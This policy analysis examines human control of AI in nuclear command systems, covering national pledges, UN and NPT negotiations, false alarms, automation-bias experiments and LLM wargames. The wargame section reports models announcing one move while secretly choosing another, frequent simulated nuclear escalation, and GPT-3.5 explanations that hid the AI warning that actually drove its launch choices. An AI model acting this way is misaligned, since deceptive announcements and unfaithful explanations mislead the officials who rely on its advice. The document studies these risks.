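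China's silence about the earlier steps is becoming more important. The Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese forces describe a move toward an "early warning counterstrike", in which China would launch its missiles after detecting an attack but before the enemy's warheads landed. China's leader would then depend heavily on the warning system's reports, and no Chinese promise clearly requires a person to check them.

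### Russia's promise and the phrase it rejects

Russia was the last of the five recognized nuclear powers to make a promise. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a Strategic Simplicity newsletter analysis of Russia's national report, found a passage on AI and nuclear decisions that its author had not seen from Moscow before and considered encouraging. In it, Russia says that its President decides on the use of nuclear weapons, as its published doctrine already provides. It adds that humans play a decisive part “in the field of nuclear weapons” and that this will remain “an absolute constant” as technology advances.

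This is the broadest scope any state has claimed, since the "field of nuclear weapons" could include warning, planning, launch and even maintenance. But it is also one of the loosest standards, because people could play a decisive role in the field as a whole while software ran some of the steps alone. The translations also differ. The newsletter quotes a promise of "strict control" by the country's top leaders, while the Arms Control Association has "strict oversight". The Russian word *kontrol* can mean either, and oversight could allow a system to run by itself while people watch.

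Russia has explained its idea of human control more fully in papers on military AI in general. In its contribution to the Secretary-General's 2025 report, Russia called human control an important constraint and said that “a human operator or the upper-level control system” should be able to step in and switch a weapon off. It also said that each state should choose its own forms of control and that these need not be direct. Its examples include making a system more reliable, limiting its types of target and how long and where it operates, training its users and supervising its manufacture.

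Most of these are precautions that people take before a weapon is used. Under this definition, a machine could choose when to fire and still be under human control if engineers had tested it well and officers had limited its targets. The United States, in its directive on autonomous weapons, also counts some judgments that commanders make in advance, but it differs in having made a separate and stricter promise for nuclear weapons.

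In its papers, Russia also treats decision support as the safe use of AI. It lists prioritizing AI that gathers and processes information for military decisions as one way to reduce risk. The United States, Britain and France, in contrast, have promised to keep humans involved in gathering and processing that information when the decision is nuclear.

Russia refuses to discuss "meaningful human control" partly because the phrase has no agreed meaning in international law. In its view, such terms only politicize the debate. It raised the same objection in a 2024 paper on autonomous weapons. In June 2026 it made a related complaint about "responsible" military AI, asking who decides whether a state's use is responsible and by what criteria (Russian Federation, 2026). Russia suspects that Western governments would write standards to suit themselves and use them to hold back "undesirable" countries.

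The complaint about vagueness is fair. No treaty defines meaningful human control, and American officials have avoided the phrase too, preferring "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is no clearer. But Russia applies its own test inconsistently. It rejects "reliability" as having no basis in law, then puts increased reliability first on its list of ways to exercise control. If each state may also choose its own forms of control, other states have no standard for judging whether it has failed. That freedom is probably a large part of the position's appeal to a government that opposes new limits on such weapons.

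These papers show how broadly the Russian government can interpret "human control", but they do not mention nuclear weapons, so they do not define the promise in the national report. One of Russia's nuclear systems may count as being under human control only if the term is interpreted broadly.

### Perimeter

Russia has published almost no technical details of Perimeter, the Soviet-built "dead hand" that Lowther and McGiffin had in mind. The best public accounts come from people who worked on it, especially Colonel Valery Yarynich, a Soviet command specialist whose recollections David Hoffman used in *The Dead Hand* (2009).

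In Hoffman's account, Perimeter stays inactive in normal times. In a crisis, the leadership can switch it on, which gives permission in advance. Two more conditions must then be met: sensors must detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and a small crew of duty officers in a deep bunker must have lost contact with the leadership. If all three conditions are met, the crew can launch command missiles, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear forces as they fly across the country. In a test in November 1984, a command missile launched an intercontinental missile this way, and Perimeter entered service early the next year.

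Soviet designers had also considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter with no crew. By Hoffman's account, the military thought this too dangerous and kept people in the bunker. Yarynich believed that Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who receives an uncertain warning is under less pressure to launch immediately if retaliation would follow a real attack anyway.

Russia still has the Perimeter system. Sergei Karakaev, commander of its land-based missile forces, said in 2011 that Perimeter existed and was on duty. Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said in 2018 that Russia had improved it. Neither described what the crew now does, and there is no reliable public evidence about whether Russia has added AI or removed the crew.

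If Perimeter still has a crew, it fits most of Russia's promise, because a person switches it on and other people choose to launch the command missiles. It is harder to reconcile with the statement that the President takes the decision. By the time the officers act, the President may be dead, and they would decide whether and when to fire. Russia could answer that the President decided by switching the system on. Other states have similar arrangements. Each British prime minister, for example, writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack destroys the government.

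The officers would still depend on the machine for almost everything they knew. They could not consult anyone outside the bunker, and the sensors would indicate that their country had been destroyed. A false reading combined with a broken communications link could look much the same to them as a real attack, though someone would first have had to activate the system.

If Russia has removed the crew, or ever does, the system would clearly violate a promise like the American one, because nobody would authorize the specific launch. It would less clearly violate Russia's own promise, because officials could say that a human played the decisive role by activating the system, and that its built-in conditions were a form of indirect control. Most people would find this a strange use of those words, but nothing Russia has published rules it out.

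Moscow also benefits from the uncertainty. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, reminded Trump of the "Dead Hand" during a quarrel on social media. Trump responded by saying he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer to Russia. A precise account of the crew's role would reassure other governments but also make the threat less frightening.

### North Korea and Israel

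North Korea has gone furthest in the opposite direction, at least on paper. Its September 2022 law gives its leader, Kim Jong Un, sole command of the nuclear forces, but if an attack endangers the command system, it requires a nuclear strike “automatically and immediately”, following a plan decided in advance.

“Automatically” may mean that North Korea has ordered its officers to fire without waiting for Kim, which would keep humans in the loop but remove the leader. That seems more likely than a launch by machine, since a reliable automatic system would need good sensors and communications that could survive an attack, and there is no public evidence that North Korea has built one. The threat is also meant to deter the United States and South Korea from trying to kill Kim at the start of a war, and for that purpose it matters little whether an officer or a computer would respond.

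Israel has never officially acknowledged that it has nuclear weapons. If it made a promise about who controls them, it would come close to admitting that they exist, so its silence is very weak evidence about its policy on AI.

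## Why UN and treaty meetings have not agreed a common rule

So far, governments have made promises of human control alone or with a partner, and other countries have tried to turn those promises into a common rule. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly approved a text by 118 votes to 9, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. In May 2026 Russia objected to similar wording at the review conference of the Nonproliferation Treaty, and the passage was removed from the draft.

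Voting rules are much of the reason these meetings have not agreed a common rule. The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so the nuclear-armed states could not stop the resolution, but they can ignore it because it does not bind them. Treaty review conferences decide by consensus, so one determined government can block almost anything.

### What Resolution 80/23 asks for

Mexico led the drafting. The UN General Assembly lists Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta as the other original sponsors, and none of the six has nuclear weapons.

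The UN General Assembly "demands" that states keep "human control and oversight" over their nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not those systems use AI, until they have eliminated nuclear weapons. Despite this wording, the Assembly can only make recommendations.

The Assembly then "urges" nuclear-weapon states that have not already done so to publish policies that affirm human control over systems containing AI and put it into practice. The states should also declare in these policies that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". This wording clearly covers a machine that decides to fire. It might also cover warning software that automatically calls a president into an emergency conference, because the call starts the decision process.

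"Nuclear-weapon states" normally means only the five recognized powers, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could argue that the Assembly was not urging them to publish anything. The demand for human control is not limited to those five powers.

Reporting is voluntary. The Assembly asks the same states to tell "relevant forums" what they have done, but only "without prejudice to national security", so a government that treats its whole command system as secret could comply while revealing almost nothing. It also wants states to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures, but it did not set a deadline or choose one body to write them. It put the subject on the agenda of its 2026 session.

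The joint promise by the United States, Britain and France already covers all actions critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision, so most of the resolution adds little to it. The resolution goes further by covering entire systems, including parts that a government might not consider critical, such as the software that routes routine messages. It also asks governments to explain how they put human control into practice, which none of the three has done publicly in much detail.

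### How the nuclear-armed states voted

Forty-four states abstained in the final vote on December 1, 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, six nuclear-armed states voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the other three nuclear-armed states abstained. Most of them had explained their positions a month earlier in the First Committee, where the Assembly's members debate disarmament.

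| State | Vote | Reason given in the committee |
|---|---|---|
| United States, United Kingdom, France | Against | The text says too little about the benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | The text is premature, and nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject first |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None |
| China | Abstained | The text overemphasizes the risks and touches on sensitive command systems |
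| India | Abstained | The subject needs more discussion, and AI could improve command systems |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text covers too few of the risks and ignores differences in what states disclose |

None of these governments argued that a machine should decide to use nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan both told the committee that humans should make such decisions.

No government asked for a separate vote on the demand for human control. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) records separate votes on only two paragraphs. One was a preamble paragraph on the technical weaknesses of AI, and the other put the subject on the 2026 agenda. Pakistan voted for both in the committee but abstained on the resolution as a whole. China abstained on both paragraphs. The votes therefore don't show whether any nuclear-armed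 state would have opposed the demand in a separate vote.

### Why governments opposed a text close to their own promises

France, speaking also for Britain and the United States, said in its *Explanation of vote* (2025) that one reason they opposed the resolution was that it "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. The three governments then repeated their own promise of human control. The Trump administration therefore endorsed the three states' wording in October 2025, seven months before it made the promise in its own national report.

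The complaint about benefits has some basis. The sponsors included a paragraph on how AI might help disarmament, such as by improving verification, and they said that nuclear uses of AI should help reduce risk. But they did not mention that AI might make warning more accurate or give a leader more time to think, which are the benefits Strategic Command cares about.

Still, this is a weak reason for Britain, France and the United States to have voted no. If balance had been their only objection, they could have abstained. Japan thought the balance was wrong and abstained, according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Australia had the same complaint but voted yes, as did Switzerland, though it wanted more on how AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war.

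The United States' opposition to UN control over AI probably also influenced its vote against Mexico's nuclear resolution. On the same day in December, the Assembly approved a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States voted against the broader resolution after supporting a similar text in 2024. It told the committee that it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". That statement was about the broader resolution. The United States' *Explanation of vote* (2025) on the nuclear resolutions gives no separate reason for opposing Mexico's text.

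That cannot explain the British and French votes, because neither country opposed the broader resolution or abstained on it. Nor did China, India or Pakistan. These five governments were apparently willing to let the UN discuss military AI but did not want it to set expectations for nuclear forces. RSIS similarly suggests that the nuclear-armed states feared even a non-binding text could create expectations about how they should behave.

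According to the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), Russia objected that the nuclear uses of AI were inseparable from the wider strategic balance, and said that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in any discussion. It also called the resolution premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means. Russia argued that without shared definitions, any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations.

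Even Switzerland, which supported the resolution, found parts of it unclear. It thought the text failed to address what is distinctive about human control of nuclear weapons, and that the passage on technical weaknesses mixed ordinary digital risks, such as intrusion, with problems specific to AI. But Russia made its own promise a few months later without defining its terms either. A government can interpret its own promise as it likes, but other governments can challenge its reading of a shared text, and Russia may object to that more than to the vagueness.

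China said parts of the resolution were commendable but complained that some paragraphs touched on sensitive issues such as nuclear command and control, according to the United Nations transcript of October 31. Nuclear command and control was the subject of the resolution, so China was in effect objecting to the discussion itself, even though the sponsors had cited China's own statement with Biden as an example for other states.

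Meeting the first of Pakistan's two objections would probably make the second harder to meet. Pakistan said that decision-support tools and autonomous weapons outside the nuclear command system could also escalate a crisis, which is close to Kimball's view. A resolution that covered those risks would be much broader and would probably ask states to disclose more. But Pakistan also thought the sponsors had ignored how differently states treat secret information.

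### The sponsors' case

Mexico could not answer these criticisms after the vote, because UN rules forbid sponsors to explain their votes on their own proposals. The day before, it had told the committee that the draft reflected other governments' proposals from consultations that began in July, and that it created no new process and cost nothing. It also warned that failing to address the risks could lead to a catastrophe.

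The resolution addresses some of the objections. It asks governments to develop any common definitions they lack, and it responds to concerns about secrecy by making reporting voluntary and putting national security first. But neither point would satisfy a government that does not want the Assembly to deal with the subject at all.

The sponsors had already compromised on the draft. Egypt regretted that they had given up a considerable part of its ambition and that the nuclear-weapon states still did not support it. Switzerland thought the changes had improved the text and widened its support. Both could be right, since the compromises may have won votes from states without nuclear weapons but not from those with them.

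### Declarations outside the UN

Britain and France have accepted a common text on AI in nuclear command and control before, when it used their own wording and came from a meeting they had chosen to join.

In February 2023 the United States published a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which it hoped other governments would endorse. The first version included the three-state promise of 2022, but the revised version, which the first group of other governments endorsed in November 2023, left it out. More than 50 states have endorsed the declaration, including Britain and France but not Russia or China.

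The sentence would have had practical meaning even for some states without nuclear weapons. Some host American early-warning radars, for example, which help inform a president's decision.

Leaving it out also let states endorse the declaration without saying anything about nuclear weapons. Russia and China, the rivals whose promises mattered most to Washington, still did not endorse it.

In September 2024, about 60 governments, including the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" at a summit in Seoul on responsible AI in the military domain. The Blueprint repeats the three states' sentence almost word for word and adds that it does not prejudice the goal of a world without nuclear weapons. It is probably the closest thing yet to a common rule, though it is not binding and neither China nor Russia endorsed it.

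The Seoul document and Resolution 80/23 both support human control and look forward to eliminating nuclear weapons, yet Britain and France endorsed the first and voted against the second just over a year later. In Seoul they were repeating their own formula in a document that also discussed the benefits of AI at length. The resolution came from a group of states without nuclear weapons, who were making demands of Britain and France and asking them to publish how they would comply. This comparison suggests that the main obstacle was who was setting the rule and what would follow from it, although the resolution's omission of AI's benefits may also have mattered.

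Support for the voluntary approach has since fallen. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration. Its 20 principles dealt with military AI in general, including human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and clear chains of command. Of the three states that wrote the nuclear formula, Britain and France signed, but this time the United States did not. China again did not sign.

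### The 2026 review conference

The parties to the Nonproliferation Treaty normally meet every five years to review how well it is working. The draft final document of the 2022 conference called for more regular dialogue on how new technologies affect nuclear risks, according to *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore* (Schiff and Ashtakala, 2026). At a preparatory meeting in 2025, Thailand warned that AI in nuclear command systems could cause "catastrophic escalation", and Brazil said it made the use of nuclear weapons more likely.

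The next conference opened in New York on April 27, 2026. Proposals to keep humans in control of nuclear command systems initially had unusually broad support. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) lists Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement (a large group of mostly developing countries) among those that endorsed some version. Cambodia stressed that the decision to use a nuclear weapon could not be delegated to an automated system. Russia called the passage on human control unnecessary.

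The final draft, which the conference president circulated on the morning of May 22, no longer contained the passage, according to *The Bomb Wins Again* (Rauf, 2026). Rauf writes that only Russia had opposed the language in earlier drafts, and that it had insisted on wording so hedged that it was meaningless.

Sethi and Samudra also report Russia's objection but do not say that Russia was alone. Both accounts are commentaries from the week after the conference and may not record what delegations said in private. The claim that Russia was alone is plausible, since the United States, Britain and France could have accepted language close to their own promise, which the American delegation was publicizing at the same conference. But the three had just rejected Mexico's resolution, so their silence does not prove they supported the passage. It is safer to say that Russia is the only state publicly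 known to have objected.

Russia's own report to the conference promised that humans would always play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons. Russia is willing to describe its own policy, but it does not want a wider group of states to turn such descriptions into a shared standard. This position is consistent with what it had told the First Committee in October.

Sethi and Samudra think the nuclear-armed states want to keep the question open so they can use it to bargain in future talks. This could be true of Russia, which wants to discuss AI together with the rest of the strategic balance and might hope to trade a commitment for something else. It seems less likely to be true of Britain and France, which have already made their commitment without asking for anything in return.

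The conference ended without a final document, so the passage would not have become an agreed rule even if it had survived. It was the third review conference in a row to end this way, after 2015 and 2022. The most visible dispute was over a paragraph naming Iran. Asked whether Iran or anyone else had blocked consensus, the conference president, Ambassador Do Hung Viet, said no one had. He had concluded there was no consensus and decided not to put the draft to a decision.

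Negotiators cut other subjects too. The final draft omitted North Korea's nuclear program and the arrangements for basing American nuclear weapons in allied countries. Rauf lists many other passages that became weaker or disappeared between drafts. In that kind of negotiation, a government can get a passage removed without a strong argument if it cares more about removing it than the supporters care about keeping it. Many of the supporters had disarmament commitments that they considered more important.

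### Follow-up in 2026

UN members held their first exchange on military AI in Geneva on June 15–17, 2026 (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). The General Assembly arranged it through the broader resolution on military AI, so the nuclear question was at most one topic among many. The meeting was informal and meant for sharing views, not negotiating a text.

The nuclear resolution was a separate item on the provisional agenda of the Assembly session that opened in September. As of early December, there seemed to be no widely reported new vote on the subject.

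If the sponsors offered the 2025 text again, the nuclear-armed states would have little reason to vote differently. Britain and France would find it harder to oppose a draft based on the Seoul wording, with a paragraph on the benefits of AI in warning systems. Such a draft might also win support from Pakistan, which endorsed that wording in 2024. Russia would probably still vote no, and so would the United States if it continued to reject any UN role in governing AI.

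## Whether a human decision stays independent when AI prepares it

The United States, Britain and France promise human involvement even in "informing" a nuclear decision, but a person can take part in every step and still contribute very little. Suppose software selects the sensor readings that matter, estimates the chance that an attack is under way and drafts three possible responses. A president with five minutes to pick one would still legally make the decision, but the software's output would have determined most of what the decision depended on. How serious this is depends on how people treat advice from machines and whether they have other evidence to check it against.

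### Shanahan's argument

Shanahan, the general who once ran the Pentagon's AI center, argues in a September 2025 article that automated launch is a well-understood danger and relatively easy to forbid. He worries more that AI will give leaders "false confidence" in the information that reaches them.

Much of that information comes from outside nuclear command, because a great many conventional sensors, networks and intelligence tools feed, or could feed, into NC3 systems. Suppose an image-recognition program mislabels some trucks as mobile missile launchers. An analyst repeats the error in a report, a chatbot summarizes the report, and an officer briefs the President on the summary. Perhaps nobody at the briefing would know that AI had played a part.

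Shanahan wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. But he warns that in a crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence, so he wants the military to trace now the ways AI could indirectly influence nuclear decisions. When he wrote, he saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. Six months later, Strategic Command described AI as integral to its mission, though it may have meant only the supporting analysis that concerns him.

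Presidents have always relied on staff to filter information and write the options, and Shanahan accepts that some of the effects of using AI might differ little from those before it. With human staff, though, a president can ask a general why he believes a report, and another officer can disagree. Offices that use the same model may also all make the same mistake and appear to confirm each other, while separate analysts tend to make different mistakes.

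### The case for AI in warning

Supporters of AI reply that better software would give leaders more accurate warning and more time, as Mineiro argued at CSIS. Shanahan agrees that AI could detect and track an adversary's forces more consistently. He thinks the risks probably outweigh the benefits if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement in them, but better detection doesn't have to do either.

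People also make serious mistakes without AI. Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, cites the Cuban Missile Crisis as a case in which misperception and rigid assumptions brought nuclear-armed states close to catastrophe. A fair assessment would therefore compare people who use AI with people who don't.

Military crews have made fatal errors both by rejecting a machine's output and by relying on it. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. In 2003 US Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn,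 2023) attributes those accidents partly to errors in automated identification and partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. Telling officers to distrust software might have prevented the 2003 accidents, but it would have been the wrong advice for the crew of the *Vincennes*.

Extra time helps mainly if a leader can use it to learn something the software did not provide. In a declaration quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, Nobel laureates ask nuclear-armed states to allow more time to check whether information is reliable. They also ask these states to involve at least two people in any decision to use nuclear force, which in the United States would end the President's sole authority.

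### Three false alarms

On November 9, 1979, displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes, although fighter planes had already taken off.

On June 3, 1980, a faulty computer chip made displays at Strategic Air Command show two missiles launched from submarines, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the numbers kept changing in ways that made no sense, displays at different command posts didn't match, and the sensors had detected nothing. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated this alarm and a second one that year, and concluded that the electronics had failed but people had evaluated the information correctly.

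The best-known case came on September 26, 1983, when a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for missiles, according to the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb*.

Petrov had less evidence than the Americans. Ground radars had not confirmed an attack, but they could not have detected a real one for several more minutes. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not fully trust the new satellites. He later said he had been far from certain. He had no power to launch missiles, so his superiors might have stopped a mistaken response even if he had passed on the warning.

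According to the Irregular Warfare Center, the usual lesson from Petrov's case is that human judgment stood between a computer error and a nuclear exchange. That lesson fits 1983 better than the American cases, in which officers mainly helped by checking a second source of evidence. If they had seen only a summary with a 95 percent likelihood of attack, they would have had much less to question. In 1980 the nonsensical numbers were themselves a clue, which software designed to turn messy data into a clear sentence could easily have hidden.

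However, good software might have helped by recognizing the test scenario in 1979 or comparing the 1983 signals with the position of the sun. Officers could have used it without losing anything, provided they could still see the original data and call the sensor sites.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even an extremely accurate system will produce mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a computer must classify 1,000 events recorded by satellites each year, including space launches, missile tests, fires and reflections. A real attack occurs once in 1,000 years on average, so one event in a million is an attack. Suppose the system recognizes 99.9 percent of attacks and wrongly reports an attack for one harmless event in 10,000.

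The satellites would record a million events over 1,000 years. In that time the system would give about one true alarm and 100 false ones, with a false alarm about once a decade. The chance that any given alarm was real would be about 1 percent.

Let p be the share of events that are attacks, d the chance of detecting an attack and f the chance of a false alarm from a harmless event. The chance that an alarm is real is then pd / (pd + (1 − p)f). An officer who hears that the system is right about 99.99 percent of harmless events could easily mistake that figure for the chance that an alarm is real.

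AI could help by reducing false alarms. If it made them ten times rarer, the system would give one false alarm per century, and the chance that an alarm was real would rise to about 9 percent. That would greatly improve safety, but most alarms would still be false.

A second source can do much more. Suppose a radar detects 99 percent of attacks and mistakes one in 1,000 harmless events for an attack. Suppose also that its errors are independent of the satellites' errors, and that officers treat an alarm as serious only if both systems report an attack.

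| What must report an attack | Attacks detected | False alarms in 1,000 years | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites alone | 99.9% | 100 | 1% |
| Satellites and an independent radar | 98.9% | 0.1 | 91% |
| Satellites and a radar that repeats one in ten of their false alarms | 98.9% | 10 | 9% |

In the last row, the sources are only partly independent, as they might be if one AI model interpreted both. Most of the benefit disappears, but the officers would still see two confirmations on their screens.

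Waiting for the radar to confirm an attack takes time, and the combined system misses slightly more real attacks. The calculation also doesn't account for the risk that an enemy blinds one of the sensors or feeds it false data.

The odds of an attack before any alarm sounds matter as well. If one event in 1,000 during a severe crisis were an attack, a satellite alarm alone would be right about 91 percent of the time. No sensor can measure those odds, so someone has to judge them from politics, intelligence and the enemy's likely plans. Petrov did this when he asked why an attack would consist of five missiles. He may have been right to be skeptical, but 1983 was a tense year, and another officer could have judged the odds of war to be unusually high.

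### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on whether people defer to AI in security decisions. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and how thoroughly they said the adviser had been tested.

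Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time after receiving advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching was not always a mistake, since about half of the advice was correct.

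Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, and civilians did so in 9.0 percent. These percentages include trials with correct advice. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

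The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust. Only about half of the advice was correct, so it would mean that people rejected around nine in ten correct recommendations. The count most likely includes people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in a first answer.

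*Black Box Warfare* (2026) used a close copy of an AI system for military targeting in two experiments with 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. They tended to resist the AI's advice, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage, but resisted less when the system had features that explained the advice, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* also reports simulations in which people may have given little weight to an AI tool's data.

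The experiment that most closely resembles a nuclear warning was much smaller and had the opposite result. In an undergraduate thesis that Tao summarizes in *AI-nuclear integration*, 113 people worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators and decide whether to launch a preemptive nuclear strike. Two of the three groups also received what they believed was an AI's risk assessment. In the last crisis, the indicators suggested low risk, but the supposed AI assessment gave a 67 percent chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a strike.

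Among participants who had seen only reliable AI advice until then, 31.4 percent launched, compared with 8.8 percent of those without AI and 9.1 percent of those who had seen the AI fail badly in an earlier crisis. The groups were small, so these percentages represent roughly 11 people in the first group and three or four in each of the others. The study also had no group advised by a human expert, who might have been just as persuasive as the AI.

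These results are less contradictory than they look, because the studies tested people under different conditions. Participants in the aircraft test knew that some advisers were still in training, and the Israeli personnel were choosing whether to carry out strikes that could kill civilians. Tao's first group, by contrast, had just seen the AI succeed four times in a row. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that similarly found people wrongly deferred to automation more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

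This fits Scharre's worry about software that users come to trust in peacetime. If it gave only one false alarm per decade, many officers would finish their assignments without seeing it fail. Tao's result suggests that letting officers experience convincing failures in training could be a simple remedy, but it would need testing on officers before anyone relied on it.

### How well civilians and cadets stand in for nuclear officers

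Horowitz and Kahn studied civilians partly because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft. They saw no reason to expect ordinary adults to do the task differently. The West Point results weaken that assumption, because civilians followed wrong advice about twice as often. Surveys of the public may therefore overstate how readily trained officers defer to AI.

The West Point study does not show that military training caused the difference. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before chatbots became common. The cadets who took part were volunteers, and 45 percent of those invited completed the survey.

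Cadets are also imperfect stand-ins for the officers who assess missile warnings. The cadets were about 23 on average, did an unfamiliar task alone, and risked nothing by making a mistake. Officers work in teams, follow procedures and can speak to the sensor sites. They may also have used the same system for years, which could make them better at noticing when it behaves oddly or more inclined to trust it. Tao points out that high stakes could make people more careful, while stress and time pressure could make them rely more on the machine.

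A president may be closer to the civilians than to the officers in experience with warning systems, since the job requires none. Surveys of the public could therefore be more informative about the final decision than about the assessment that precedes it, though no survey can reproduce the pressure on a president who believes missiles are coming.

### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated nuclear crises with no human involved. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action and then secretly chose one, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

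At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. Claude did so in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war happened only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from the rest of each scenario, but the result suggests that testing a model only in slow-moving crises could be misleading.

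The rules also encouraged escalation, because the side that escalated further generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) uses an even more extreme setup, in which only one country has nuclear weapons and launching them wins the game immediately. A model that recommends a strike under those rules may simply be following its instructions to win.

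In a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found far less nuclear use. They asked eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 percent of answers. The models chose either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers.

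The 2 percent figure is a share of individual choices, while Payne's 95 percent is a share of whole games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides made about 31 choices in total. If each choice independently had a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it at least once. That would account for much of the gap between 2 and 95 percent. The competitive rules and repeated exchanges with an opponent probably explain some of the rest.

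Jensen and colleagues' most useful finding for decision support may be that the models' answers were unstable. The researchers asked each question five times, and a model gave the same answer every time for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. An officer who asked once would see a single recommendation and might not realize that the next run could contradict it. The models also chose nuclear options 31 percent of the time when the acting country was North Korea and 10 percent when it was the United States, though some of that gap could reflect real differences in strategy.

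Neither study had people answer the same questions, so they cannot show that the models were more aggressive than human leaders. Lamparth and colleagues' *Human vs. Machine* compared models with 107 national security experts in an earlier US–China wargame. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, but that game had no nuclear options. League and Dawson (2026) ran their own simulated border crisis with AI players and concluded in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody knows what causes the escalation.

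Above all, these games cannot show what a person would do with a model's advice. As Computer Weekly points out, Payne did not study automation bias. A general might immediately reject a recommendation to use nuclear weapons, or might never receive one if the military used the model only to summarize intelligence. But if a model regularly listed a nuclear threat among the reasonable options, officials might come to see such threats as normal even if they never accepted its top recommendation.

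Tao's thesis suggests that a model's explanation of its decision can leave out what influenced it. Tao gave the crisis test to older language models as well as people. GPT-3.5 chose to launch in nine of ten runs after the false AI warning, and in none of ten without it. In five of those nine runs, its explanation omitted the AI warning and described the underlying data as alarming. A president who read that explanation would think the indicators supported a strike, although they suggested the opposite.

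## Whether a promise of human control can be checked

Other governments could check only part of a promise of human control, because most of the evidence is in secret software and procedures. The methods proposed so far would mostly show whether a government had thought seriously about its promise, and few would catch a government determined to break it. Officials with security clearances can examine their own country's systems much more closely, but foreign governments would have to trust what those officials reported.

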